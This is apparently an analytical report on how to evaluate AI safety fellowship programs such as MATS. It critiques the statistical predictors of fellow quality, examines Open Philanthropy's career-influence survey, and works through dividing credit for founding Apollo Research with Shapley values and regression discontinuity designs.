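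The summary may still be closer to the truth than the figures. MATS tested each model on the same fellows used to fit it, and in that case even k random predictors explain k / (n − 1) of the variance among n people on average. Adjusted R² is a standard correction for this. MATS lists five predictors for cohort 7.0 and nine for each of the other two.

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | Variance explained, as reported | Average for random numbers | After correction |
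|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The features for cohort 7.0 therefore did no better than random numbers would. The correction would be larger with smaller samples, and MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts instead of 57 and 67. Range restriction has the opposite effect, so applications may contain more information than the last column suggests. The ratings are also noisy. If half of the variation in ratings came from mentors' own rating habits, even a perfect measure of fellows' ability could explain only the other half.

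In MATS cohort 9.0, mentors rated fellows with a referee from an AI safety organization 7.65 out of 10 on average, and other fellows 7.31. But once MATS accounted for its reviewers' scores, adding whether a fellow had such a referee left the share of variance explained at 18 percent (MATS, *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*).

### Four ratings, one impression

Mentors' separate scores might help to identify future leads if they distinguished fellows who carry out experiments well from those who understand which experiments matter. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* suggests that mentors mostly give one overall score. MATS calculated the weighted average of the four scores that captures the most variation between fellows. In cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, it captured between 60 and 69 percent, compared with 25 percent if the scores were unrelated and 100 percent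 if they always moved together. The four scores had nearly equal weight, and the results imply a typical correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 between any two of them.

MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects every score. But *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes halo error from "true halo", where someone really is good at everything. One mentor's scores aren't enough to tell which it is. Some fellows had more than one evaluation, which MATS averaged but could compare instead. If a mentor's score for execution agrees much better with the same mentor's score for mission than with a second mentor's score for execution, most of the agreement between the first mentor's scores comes from the rater.

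The four scores also don't measure what distinguishes a lead, such as whether the fellow chose the question, changed the plan for good reasons or could direct someone else's work. A mentor who mainly wants fast, reliable experiments could reasonably give a 9 to a fellow who never proposed an experiment. Kidd has said that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about research execution and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy.

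Ratings may be even less useful for judging the program over time. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, a period in which the applicant pool grew and MATS added a central review. MATS took this to mean that the applicant pool probably limits quality more than the selection method does. Mentors may instead be comparing fellows with the ones they had before, in which case the average would stay near 7 even if every cohort were better than the last.

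### Research independence and research taste

In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, human reviewers scored each application on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. Only the first is named after the quality that defines a lead. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four scores together explained 16 and 18 percent of the variance in mentor ratings, or about 12 percent in each cohort after the same correction. MATS wrote that the independence score looked meaningful in both cohorts, but it did not compute confidence intervals for individual features because the samples were too small.

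A larger sample would not settle whether the score predicts leadership. Mentors don't rate independence, so a strong correlation would show only that applicants who look independent later get high ratings from their mentors. For summer 2026, MATS replaced these human scores with the language model's rubrics. MATS tried a simple version of the new grading on old applications, counting the skills that the model labeled familiar, applied or expert. These counts explained 5 and 6 percent of the variance, barely more than three random numbers would. MATS warned that the full rubric contains more information and that nobody had run it on the earlier applications.

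Research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing, is the other candidate. The 2026 test asked applicants to assess a hypothetical research direction, and 393 of the empirical applicants who reached the streams took it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* sorts them by result:

| Result | Applicants | Share ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
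| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for cheating with AI | 24 | 12% |

The test predicted who was ranked about as well as the composite did on the same people (AUC 0.63 versus 0.62). The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test measures something the composite misses. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, using both raised the AUC to 0.67, but the improvement could be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval ran from −0.005 to 0.095.

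These results are weaker evidence about the test than they appear. Streams chose whether to use it, and some probably considered the scores when they ranked applicants, which would make the test look predictive even if it measured nothing useful. Applicants flagged for cheating averaged 64.2 points, against 64.4 for those who exceeded expectations, so an applicant with an AI system can match the best honest scores. In May, MATS had no mentor ratings for this cohort to compare with the test scores, but the main program has since finished, so MATS could now make that comparison.

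For autumn 2026, MATS still asked empirical applicants to take one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical implementation. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant's account, describes two tests of about an hour and a half each, neither of which the applicant found easy to prepare for. The coding test had changed, and applicants had to write evaluations of text produced by a language model.

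Watching people work may reveal qualities that an application form misses. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who runs his own selection process, had trained 23 of the summer 2026 applicants. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked 8 of the 14 trainees whose composite fell below the bar and 5 of the 9 who cleared it, almost the same proportion. But some of those rankings may be Nanda's own, and those would show only that he likes the people he trained.

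### Research plans, extensions and papers

Once a program is under way, evaluators can also look at what fellows produce, such as the research plans that MATS grades. These plans are relevant because a lead has to be able to design a line of work. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that plan grades correlated with mentor ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, and with whether a fellow later published at 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04. With samples of 72 to 100 fellows, a correlation must exceed about 0.2 to rule out chance, so only the first of these six figures comes close. Plan grades could still predict leadership, because they measure something different from a mentor's satisfaction, but nobody has checked.

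Acceptance into the MATS extension can't identify the few fellows who will lead, because most fellows now continue. It might have been a better indicator in spring 2024, when applicants also had to convince a funder outside MATS. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 36 of 50 applicants were successful, and that acceptance depended on a mentor's endorsement, a good plan and independent funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. By January 2026, MATS no longer listed the funding requirement.

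Publication is the latest outcome that MATS tried to predict, though it is a weak definition of leadership. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78, which MATS called a moderate signal. MATS tested each model on the same people it had used to build it, and warned that these in-sample figures were probably optimistic. The table estimates by how much. Its last column converts the share of variance that random predictors explain into an AUC, assuming normally distributed scores, five predictors for the first two cohorts and nine for the others.

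| Cohort | Fellows | Published | Reported AUC | Rough AUC from random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Random numbers would have done about as well as the applications, and better in cohort 8.0. The cohort 8.0 result suggests that MATS's software limited how closely the model could fit the data, so the true chance levels may be somewhat lower than the column shows. All four of MATS's confidence intervals lie above 0.5, but they describe the same in-sample fit and don't correct for overfitting. MATS could test the model more fairly by building it on some cohorts and testing it on others.

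The review score for past publications contributed most to predicting publication in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. It makes sense that people who have published will publish again, but this doesn't help to find leads. The cohort 9.0 result also reflects how quickly fellows published, because they had had only about six months to do so.

### First impressions of 60 juniors

Experienced researchers may notice promise that application scores miss. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a post from early 2023, includes figures from an anonymous senior AI safety researcher. The researcher listed people they had met before 2021 who were then junior or new to the field, including sixty juniors already motivated by AI safety. For each person, the researcher guessed how promising they had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now, often after searching online for what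 they had done since.

On a ten-point scale, the researcher's ratings of people's promise had changed by an average of 0.05 since the first impression, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The researcher took this to mean that the first impressions were right on average but fairly noisy. The two people now rated highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher concluded that they were "pretty bad" at picking out great people from one meeting.

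The researcher made both sets of ratings in one sitting, reconstructing the first from memory after learning how at least some of these careers had turned out. People who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it, which would make the early impressions look more accurate than they were. The researcher said they didn't take the numbers too seriously for this reason. An average change near zero also means little when the same person chose both numbers.

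It's also unclear from the figures how informative the impressions were. Most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8. If their standard deviation was 1 at both times, the correlation between the first impression and the later one would be only 0.06, and a meeting would be almost useless for spotting talent. If it was 1.5 at both times, the correlation would be 0.58, and a meeting would be a better predictor than anything in MATS's data.

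The researcher's highest early ratings mostly held steady or fell a little, while the low ones tended to rise. Noise alone produces this pattern, because an unusually high first rating is partly luck. Even the top early ratings meant only that a person would more likely than not get a job at an AI safety organization or achieve something similar. They didn't forecast leadership, or predict that anyone would probably be a top-tier researcher.

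The post also describes Beth Barnes, who became a lead after poor early signals. She had an unsuccessful research internship, decided she wasn't suited to technical research, and later came close to losing jobs twice. She thinks she probably scored below a bootcamp's usual admission standard on its coding test. By the time of the post, she ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center. Her case shows that selectors can reject future leads, but not how often, because people with equally bad signals who left the field had no reason to write in.

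Barnes, who had also made hiring decisions as a manager, wrote that employers usually care about how fast someone will grow, which is harder to judge than present skill. She added that people's results in work trials depended heavily on how much attention she had given them. A program could measure growth by giving fellows the same kind of task at the start and the end, with graders who don't know which came first. Unlike an application score, this measure could rise because the program worked.

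### A test against leadership itself

None of the 31 MATS analyses uses leadership as an outcome, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether any indicator in this field predicts it. MATS tested the earlier steps separately, from application to ranking, to mentor rating and to publication. When each step only weakly predicts the next, an early score can tell us almost nothing about leadership. For example, if an application score correlates at 0.4 with mentor ratings, and mentor ratings correlate at 0.3 with later leadership, the score's correlation with leadership through that route is 0.12.

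*Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, by Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, compared admission records with later careers for 4,659 alumni of US programs that train physicians to do research. Grades, medical admission test scores and other standard application data did not predict how alumni did in training, how much research they later did or where they worked, even when only the top and bottom fifths were compared. Range restriction may explain part of this result, since everyone in the sample had been strong enough to get in. Having a research job is also a weaker outcome than leading research. The study still shows that evaluators can link old admission files to outcomes many years later.

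MATS has enough records to attempt this for leads, including mentor ratings for 370 fellows in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. It could first define a lead and choose two or three indicators, such as the independence score and the plan grade, so that it couldn't pick the best of 30 indicators afterward. Five years after each cohort, starting in 2029, people who hadn't seen the scores would search public records for evidence that an alumnus had chosen a research question, found funding and directed other people's work. They would record unclear cases as unknown.

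If 37 of the 370 (10 percent) became leads, an indicator with a true AUC of 0.65 would typically have a 95 percent interval of about 0.55 to 0.75, narrow enough to distinguish it from chance. With only the 93 fellows of cohort 9.0 and about nine leads, the interval would run from 0.45 to 0.85. Rejected applicants have scores too, so following them would reduce range restriction, but evaluators would then have to separate the program's effect from the indicator's.

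A score can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Fellows with high mentor ratings get strong references and are more likely to win an extension, either of which could help them become leads. To avoid this, MATS could ask a second researcher, who would write no references, to judge each fellow. MATS would then keep these judgments sealed until the outcomes were known.

The sealed judgment could be a forecast of the probability that the fellow will be directing other people's research in five years. An evaluator could score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 for a lead and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. If 10 percent of fellows become leads, a forecaster who gives every fellow a 10 percent chance will average 0.09. A forecaster who correctly identifies a fifth of fellows as having a 30 percent chance, and the rest as having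 a 5 percent chance, will average 0.08. The score improves only slightly, but a program with the second set of forecasts could find 60 percent of its future leads among 20 percent of its fellows.

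## Dividing credit: a funder's survey and the founding of Apollo Research

Even an evaluator who could identify every future lead would have to decide which program to credit, because many strong candidates attend more than one. MATS and Refine could both list Timaeus, for example, and if a lead went through a part-time course, a fellowship and an incubator, all three programs can truthfully list that person.

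### Fellows who appear on several lists

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* provides the best evidence of how common this is. During a summer project, apparently in 2025, Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, including MATS, Pivotal, Talos and the GovAI and ERA fellowships. Of these, 139 (21.5 percent) had done at least one other AI safety fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 (11.1 percent) afterward, so 13 had done both.

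About 20 percent of ERA fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 7 percent of MATS fellows. MATS is therefore more often the last program before a job, which makes it easy to credit MATS with the job and overlook what ERA did earlier.

The alumni counts for the nine programs add up to 665, 18 more than the number of people, but the real overlap is probably larger. Clay reports nine direct links between GovAI and IAPS, a policy fellowship, but only four IAPS alumni with any other fellowship, so he may have listed some people under just one program. He also relied on LinkedIn, where he thought people often leave out less competitive programs. Anyone still in a fellowship when he looked had not yet had the chance to do another.

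Clay also estimated that 80 percent of the alumni he profiled were still working in AI safety. He called this figure directional because he had produced it quickly with AI tools and his own judgment. When a reader asked how he defined working in AI safety, Clay said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also thought his profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni. If none of the others had stayed in the field, the share of all alumni still in it would be between 27 and 40 percent. The dataset doesn't record who leads research.

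A record that someone attended two fellowships doesn't show how to divide credit between them. One commenter thought that some people need about three months of funding and mentorship to change careers and others need six. For those who need six, both fellowships may have been necessary. Another commenter wondered whether some fellows return mainly for the money, in which case a grant could have replaced the second fellowship.

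### How Open Philanthropy scored 34 influences

Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, tried to find out how much each influence mattered by asking people directly. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran its survey between September and November 2020. Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they wanted to know what had helped people into longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future, so that the funder could make better grants. Most of this work concerned AI risk, biological threats, or the growth of the effective altruism community.

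Open Philanthropy asked advisors in these fields to recommend people with especially valuable careers ahead of them. One guideline was that the advisor would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being barred from the field. The funder invited 242 people to take a survey that took perhaps three hours, offering each of them $200, and 217 answered, or about 90 percent.

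The funder then gave every respondent a weight for the expected value of their career. One advisor weighted all 217, others adjusted the weights where they disagreed, and the funder averaged the results. A person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with a weight of 50. Most weights were below 100, but a few were far higher. The funder acknowledged that the weights were guesses. They depended on the same kind of early judgment that has proved noisy elsewhere in the field. As a check, Rose dropped the roughly 30 percent of respondents with the lowest weights, and the main results barely changed.

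Respondents first described what had mattered in their lives without seeing a list. They then answered questions about 34 named influences, which included organizations, books, blogs and discussion groups. Open Philanthropy computed four metrics from the answers:

- Top factors: the share of all answers that named an item when respondents listed the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do.
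- Mentions: the share of respondents who brought up an item anywhere in their free-text answers about their lives.
- Impact points: a score based on ratings of each of the 34 influences.
- Top influences: the share of all answers that named an item when respondents chose the three most helpful of the 34.

Impact points come closest to a division of credit. An influence received 1 point from a respondent it had helped slightly, 3 from one it had helped, and 10 from one it had helped a lot. It lost the same number of points for the corresponding answers about harm. Respondents could choose each of the two extreme answers for at most three influences. If they ticked more than one answer for the same influence, the funder took the average, so ticking both "slightly hindered" and "helped" gave (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point.

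The funder multiplied each score by the respondent's weight, added up the results for each influence, and divided by the total for all influences:

share of influence i = (sum of weight × score for i) / (sum of weight × score for all influences).

No influence received more than 10 percent of the points, and the highest-scoring influence received about 40 times as many as the lowest. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts had more than 100 times the impact of the rest, but they concluded that impact was spread more evenly than that.

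### What the points do and do not divide

The shares add up to 100 percent, but respondents did not divide a fixed number of points among the influences on their careers. Someone who gave three influences the highest rating and rated the other 31 as having "helped" would hand out 123 points, while someone who credited a single influence with helping a lot would hand out 10. If all respondents had equal weight, the first would affect the totals 12 times as much as the second. The funder could have avoided this by asking everyone to divide 100 points, with the option to assign some to "none of these."

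Rose acknowledged that the values of 1, 3 and 10 were also a choice. If one influence helped three people a lot and another helped 12 people moderately, the second wins by 36 points to 30. If "helped a lot" were worth 20 points instead, the first would win by 60 to 36. The scale also limits how uneven the results can be, because among the influences that helped a person, none can count more than ten times as much as another. This limit may explain part of the evenness that surprised Rose and Zabel.

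A program with a small share of the total may still have done a lot for the people it reached. Suppose all 217 respondents had equal weights and gave out 40 points each, and ten alumni of a small fellowship each gave it 10 points. The fellowship would have about 1 percent of all points but a quarter of the points its alumni gave out. The funder didn't adjust the scores for an influence's size or cost, so neither the 10 percent nor the factor of 40 shows which program did the most per participant or per dollar.

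The ranking also depended on whether respondents saw the list first. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the metrics that used the list, but 13th or 15th on the metrics that didn't. Rose suspected that when people were asked whether an organization had helped them, they sometimes answered whether they liked it instead. Seeing the list may also remind people of help they had forgotten. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20 percent named one organization, work or group as a top factor in their lives, then passed it over for a different one when choosing from the list. Rose recommended giving the four metrics about equal weight because each had flaws.

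When a program surveys its own alumni, it asks the most heavily prompted version of the question, because respondents see only one name. When Open Philanthropy's respondents could name anything, only 45 to 50 percent of their answers clearly involved effective altruism or related ideas and communities. Others were answers such as "supportive family" and "naturally open-minded mindset". Adding specific people to the comparison also changed the result. On the top-factors metric, organizations got about 40 percent of the credit and individuals about 30 percent, and most of the rest went to written work and discussion groups. A fellow who credits a fellowship may therefore mostly be crediting one mentor.

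When someone named coaching by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the funder gave half the credit to the organization and half to the coach. It also split credit evenly between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality for workshops they ran jointly, on the advice of the Center's Anna Salamon. A fixed split prevents double counting, but nobody measured whether the two parties had contributed equally.

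Crediting employers created a similar problem. OpenAI scored much better when the funder applied the weights, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that the company had increased their impact. A program that helped them get jobs there might receive fewer points than OpenAI, especially if it had helped them years earlier.

### Who was missing from the survey

The survey sampled people whom the advisors already considered promising. Rose called it "primarily data about success stories", because it captured little about people who started toward this work and left, or who were put off by one of the influences. An organization that inspired ten people and drove away thirty could score well. Some advisors who recommended respondents worked for organizations on the list, which could also have biased the results.

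Open Philanthropy ran the survey and knew who had given which answers, and many respondents might someday want its money. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's own ranking, partly because of this and partly because some respondents may have credited it for organizations it had funded. The public version shows only the top ten for each metric because Rose feared that publishing the low scores would create stronger negative impressions than the evidence supported. This protects small organizations from unfair judgment, but outsiders can't see which programs did badly or check why.

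On average, respondents had first heard about effective altruism or related ideas in 2015. Rose estimated that two to four years often passed between that first contact and the involvement that would lead an advisor to recommend someone. Most of the effects in the survey probably date from 2015 to 2018, so a program that started in 2019 would have looked weak even if it was good. MATS didn't exist yet, and a funder that wanted to know about today's fellowships would need a new survey.

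The survey also wasn't specific to leads. Some respondents were still undecided about their work, and a high weight meant a valuable career of any kind. Evaluators could still apply its methods to leads, and the founding of Apollo Research shows how many parties they would have to ask about.

### Who helped found Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn attended MATS in the winter of 2022-23. On May 29, 2023, Apollo Research (2023) announced itself as a new London organization that would test AI models for deception, with Hobbhahn as chief executive. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo now evaluates models before release for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hobbhahn clearly meets the plain definition of an independent research lead.

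In MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Hobbhahn says that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people who have similar research plans and are also good to work with. At MATS, many of the future team could follow each other's progress and get to know one another before committing to anything.

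This explanation makes the claim more credible than a bare rating, because someone could check it by asking each founder where they met. Apollo Research wrote at its launch that many of its starting team of eight had worked together before, but didn't say where. Hobbhahn still has a tie to MATS, where he later became a mentor.

Besides MATS, Hobbhahn attended the 2021-22 edition of AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program. In a comment meant to help donors decide whether to fund the camp, he wrote that it had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety. He said MATS had affected him more, but guessed that it cost about 50 times as much. Nobody appears to have asked him whether the camp led him to apply to MATS. If it did, it was as necessary to Apollo as MATS was, even though its influence felt weaker.

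Hobbhahn also had a grant. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* records a $30,103 stipend, awarded in July 2022, for nine months of independent safety research alongside his doctorate. The same grantmakers had made the grant under the Long-Term Future Fund, and they list Apollo's founding among its outcomes. They don't say whether he would have done the research without the money. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) also lists $316,000 for MATS in June 2022, a few months before Hobbhahn's cohort began. If that money helped pay for his cohort, the fund could claim credit for Apollo twice, through his stipend and through MATS.

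Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, mentored Hobbhahn at MATS. In the comments on Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a funding appeal from the summer of 2023, Hubinger wrote that Apollo's plans were close to the ones he would choose for a new organization. He committed $100,000 of a joint $300,000 with another donor, Tristan Hume, and declared his tie to Hobbhahn as a conflict of interest. Hubinger had also mentored Jesse Hoogland in the same cohort, and later backed Timaeus. The cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, and Hubinger's fellows went on to found two of the most prominent organizations to come out of it. MATS can claim credit for bringing Hubinger and these fellows together, but his mentoring, or his skill at choosing fellows, might explain more of the result than anything MATS did for all 58.

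Several funders paid for Apollo's first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. By the time of the appeal, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about $500,000 and other donors less than $200,000 in total. Apollo already had some starter funding when it launched, so the later grants may have affected its size more than whether it existed. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, gave it a legal home as its fiscal sponsor, and Hobbhahn and his colleagues had to decide to start it.

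### Two founders, two kinds of claim

Timaeus's founders made a more modest claim. MATS published an unsigned answer about Timaeus, presumably Hoogland's, from its 2024 alumni survey. Asked how the program had influenced the new organization, the respondent said it was "very hard to say", and that something like the agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, "but we probably accelerated it by more than a year". The "we" may mean MATS and its fellows together, or only the people who founded Timaeus.

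Other founders answered differently. The respondent from Cadenza Labs wrote that probably no version of the organization would have happened otherwise. The respondent from PRISM Eval said that a version of theirs "possibly" would have, but that MATS had sped things up by more than six months and made the result much better.

Hobbhahn's claim about Apollo concerns an organization and the Timaeus claim concerns an agenda. Neither is about whether a person became a lead. Before he reached MATS, Hobbhahn was studying for a doctorate in machine learning, had published safety research and had won a stipend, so without MATS he might have led a different team, perhaps later. In that case MATS would have helped create Apollo without adding a lead. Without MATS, other people might have developed the Timaeus agenda while Hoogland did something else. He would then be an added lead, even though MATS had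 only sped up his agenda.

Taken literally, the two claims also give MATS credit for very different amounts of time. By December 2026 Apollo had existed for three and a half years, and if it owed its existence to MATS, MATS could claim all of that time and whatever follows. For Timaeus it could claim a little over one year. The founders may have had equally good experiences but different ideas of what would have happened without MATS.

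MATS quoted the stronger claim, Hobbhahn's statement about Apollo, when advertising its summer 2026 program. It also quoted Hoogland, but only as saying that MATS is his top recommendation for people considering the field. The advertisement did not mention that a founder of Timaeus had thought the agenda would probably exist anyway.

### When the credits add up to zero or three

Evaluators usually credit a program with the difference between what happened and what would have happened if that program alone had been missing. This marginal credit works well for one program but can produce strange totals when added up across several.

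Suppose a researcher attends programs A, B and C and becomes a lead. If any two of the three would have been enough, the researcher would still have become a lead without A, so A's marginal credit is 1 − 1 = 0. The same holds for B and C, so the three programs together get no credit for a lead they produced.

Now suppose all three programs were necessary. Without A there would be no lead, so A's marginal credit is 1 − 0 = 1. The same is true of B and C, so the credits add up to 3 for a single lead. This error also understates the cost per lead. If each program had spent $50,000 on the researcher, each could report a cost of $50,000 per lead, although producing the lead took $150,000.

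The Shapley value avoids both results. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommended it to people comparing charities. Under this method, each program's credit is the change it makes when it joins, averaged over every order in which the programs could join one at a time.

Three programs can join in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. If any two are enough, the researcher becomes a lead when the second program joins. Each program is second in two of the six orders, so each gets 2/6, or a third. If all three are necessary, the third program to join makes the difference. Each is third in two of the six orders, so again each gets a third. In general, the share of program i among n programs is

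φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S + i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S of programs that leaves out i, s is the number of programs in the group, and v is the number of leads that a group would produce.

The shares aren't always equal. Suppose A was essential but also needed either B or C. A makes the difference when it joins second or third, as it does in four of the six orders. B makes the difference only in the order ABC, and C only in ACB.

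| What the lead needed | Marginal credit of A, B and C | Total | Shapley values of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one program | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any two programs | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| All three programs | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A, and either B or C | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Sempere's example of marginal credit adding up to zero is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently. Neither gets any marginal credit, because the other would have invented it anyway. Under the Shapley value, each gets half the credit.

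Four properties completely determine the Shapley value. The shares add up to the total, and contributors who could replace each other get equal shares. A contributor who never makes a difference gets nothing. If a project consists of two separate parts, a contributor's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts. The order in which the programs happened doesn't affect the shares, so MATS gets no extra credit for coming after AI Safety Camp.

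Sempere applied the same method to a post worth 100 units, with several equally qualified applicants who had nothing else to do. With two applicants, the organization gets 66.7 units and each applicant gets 16.7. With n applicants, the organization's share is n/(n + 1), so with seven it gets 87.5 units. (Sempere's figure for seven, 85.7, is the value for six.) Whoever creates a post that many people could fill gets most of the credit, which is a reason to value founders who create such posts.

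### What Apollo's shares would be

To calculate Shapley values for Apollo, an evaluator would need to know what every combination of contributors would have achieved. Suppose there were six contributors: Hobbhahn, his colleagues, MATS, Hubinger, the Long-Term Future Fund and the startup funders. They can form 64 combinations, including the one with nobody in it. If Hobbhahn's statement is right, every combination without MATS fails, and presumably so does every combination without Hobbhahn. That leaves 16 combinations, but only the one with all six happened, so nobody knows what the other 15 would have produced.

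If Hobbhahn is right that Apollo would not exist without MATS, MATS's share of the credit for Apollo is between 17 and 50 percent. Apollo needed both MATS and Hobbhahn, so they get equal shares. Each gets half if the two together would have been enough, and a sixth if all six contributors were necessary.

These figures depend on whom the evaluator counts. Treating MATS and Hubinger as one contributor would raise the minimum to a fifth, and adding AI Safety Camp as a separate one would lower it to a seventh. Sempere found the same problem with a hypothetical charity that spends $100,000 on reminders to attend government vaccination clinics. The charity's cost per vaccination was $0.40 when he treated the government as one body and $2.20 when he divided it into ten necessary agencies. A program could improve its apparent results by grouping its partners together, so evaluators should fix the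 list of contributors before they calculate anything.

### Why the next grant needs the marginal figure

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the same problem, defends marginal credit. In its example, Victoria hears about effective giving from one organization, finds good animal charities through another, and donates $1 million. If the donation depended on her and both organizations, each of them made a difference of $1 million. On this view, the mistake is to add the three figures together. How much difference all three made together is a separate question, and the answer is also $1 million.

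This is a strong argument when a funder is deciding what to do. Suppose that programs A, B and C are all necessary to produce one lead, other funders have already paid for A and B, and C needs a grant. Funding C would produce one lead, while spending the money on a separate project would produce half a lead on average. A funder who compares Shapley values would credit C with a third of a lead and the other project with half, choose the other project, and leave the field with half a lead fewer on average. Comparing the marginal figures, 1 and 0.5, leads to the right choice.

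The marginal figure can also mislead with the same numbers. Suppose three funders, none of them committed yet, each choose between one of the programs and a separate project of their own. If each expects the other two to fund their programs, each calculates a marginal gain of 1 and funds a program too, and together they produce one lead. If they compared Shapley values instead, each would choose a separate project, and together they would produce 1.5.

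Sempere used a similar example, taken from Rohin Shah, to argue that funders should maximize Shapley value. Shah had raised it in reply to the defense of marginal credit. The post's author answered that a funder who calculated the marginal figure properly would include the gain from coordinating with the others. Shah agreed in theory, but thought that organizations' actual estimates leave this gain out.

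A marginal estimate also has to allow for how other funders would react. If Open Philanthropy had turned Apollo down and another funder had given the same sum, Open Philanthropy's grant would in effect have paid for whatever that funder did with its money instead. Funders can badly misjudge what others will give. According to Apollo's appeal, several had assumed that somebody else had already covered its entire funding gap, or wanted to give less because they expected others to give more, while three research positions were still unfunded.

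A funder choosing its next grant should therefore estimate the marginal effect, given what others have committed and how they would respond to the grant. For totals across several programs, such as the number of leads a group of fellowships produced, it needs shares of credit that add up to the actual number of people.

### Questions that would make claims comparable

Programs could collect most of what either calculation requires. They could pool their lists of leads, with the leads' permission, so that nobody is counted twice. An evaluator working for all the programs could then ask each lead an open question about what had mattered, before naming any program. The evaluator would next ask the same two questions about every program, grant and mentor in the lead's history: how likely is it that you would be leading research now without this, and if you would, how much later would you have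 started?

The evaluator could also ask about pairs of influences. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo needed MATS, but he has not said whether he would have applied to MATS without AI Safety Camp, or whether Hubinger's mentoring outside MATS would have been enough. His answers would still be guesses about how his past might have gone, but they would cover more than one program's contribution.

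## Comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants

An evaluator can look at what happened to rejected applicants instead of relying on leads' guesses about what would have happened without the program. The most useful applicants to compare with fellows are those who ranked just below the admission cutoff. The auditor proposed regression discontinuity to supply the comparison that the 2026 audit found missing. This method estimates a program's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff.

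### From a score to an effect

Suppose a program scores its applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone who gets 70 or more. An applicant who scores 71 is probably no more able than one who scores 69, since a different reviewer could easily have scored them the other way round, but only the first attends. An evaluator can compare what applicants just above and just below the cutoff, say from 65 to 75, are doing a few years later.

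Scores still carry some information inside the window, so part of any difference comes from the scores themselves. Suppose that two years later 60 percent of the people just above the cutoff work in AI safety, compared with 45 percent of those just below, and that on each side the share rises by one percentage point for every extra point of score. The average scores of the two groups, 72.5 and 67.5, are 5 points apart, which explains 5 of the 15 percentage points. The other 10 are the jump at the cutoff, which the method attributes to the program. An evaluator can estimate both parts at once by fitting

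outcome = a + b × admitted + c × (score − cutoff) + error,

where "admitted" is 1 for people above the cutoff and 0 for those below, c is the slope and b is the jump.

The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have had the same prospects at the cutoff without the program. That fails if someone can change a score to get a particular applicant in, as when a director raises a favorite from 69 to 70. Evaluators check for this by counting applicants at each score, because unusually many 70s and few 69s suggest tampering. They also check whether anything that predates the decision, such as earlier publications, jumps at the cutoff. Admission to the program should be the only thing that changes there. If applicants above the cutoff also received a travel grant, b would include its effect. The model must also fit how outcomes vary with score, because fitting a straight line to a curve can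 produce a jump that isn't there.

Many programs make exceptions to their cutoffs. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of admission from 20 to 70 percent, instead of from 0 to 100, evaluators call the design fuzzy and divide the jump in outcomes by the jump in admissions. A 10-point jump in outcomes would then mean a 20-point effect on the people whose admission depended on the cutoff. With or without exceptions, the result applies only to people near the cutoff.

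### Two studies of scientists who just missed a grant

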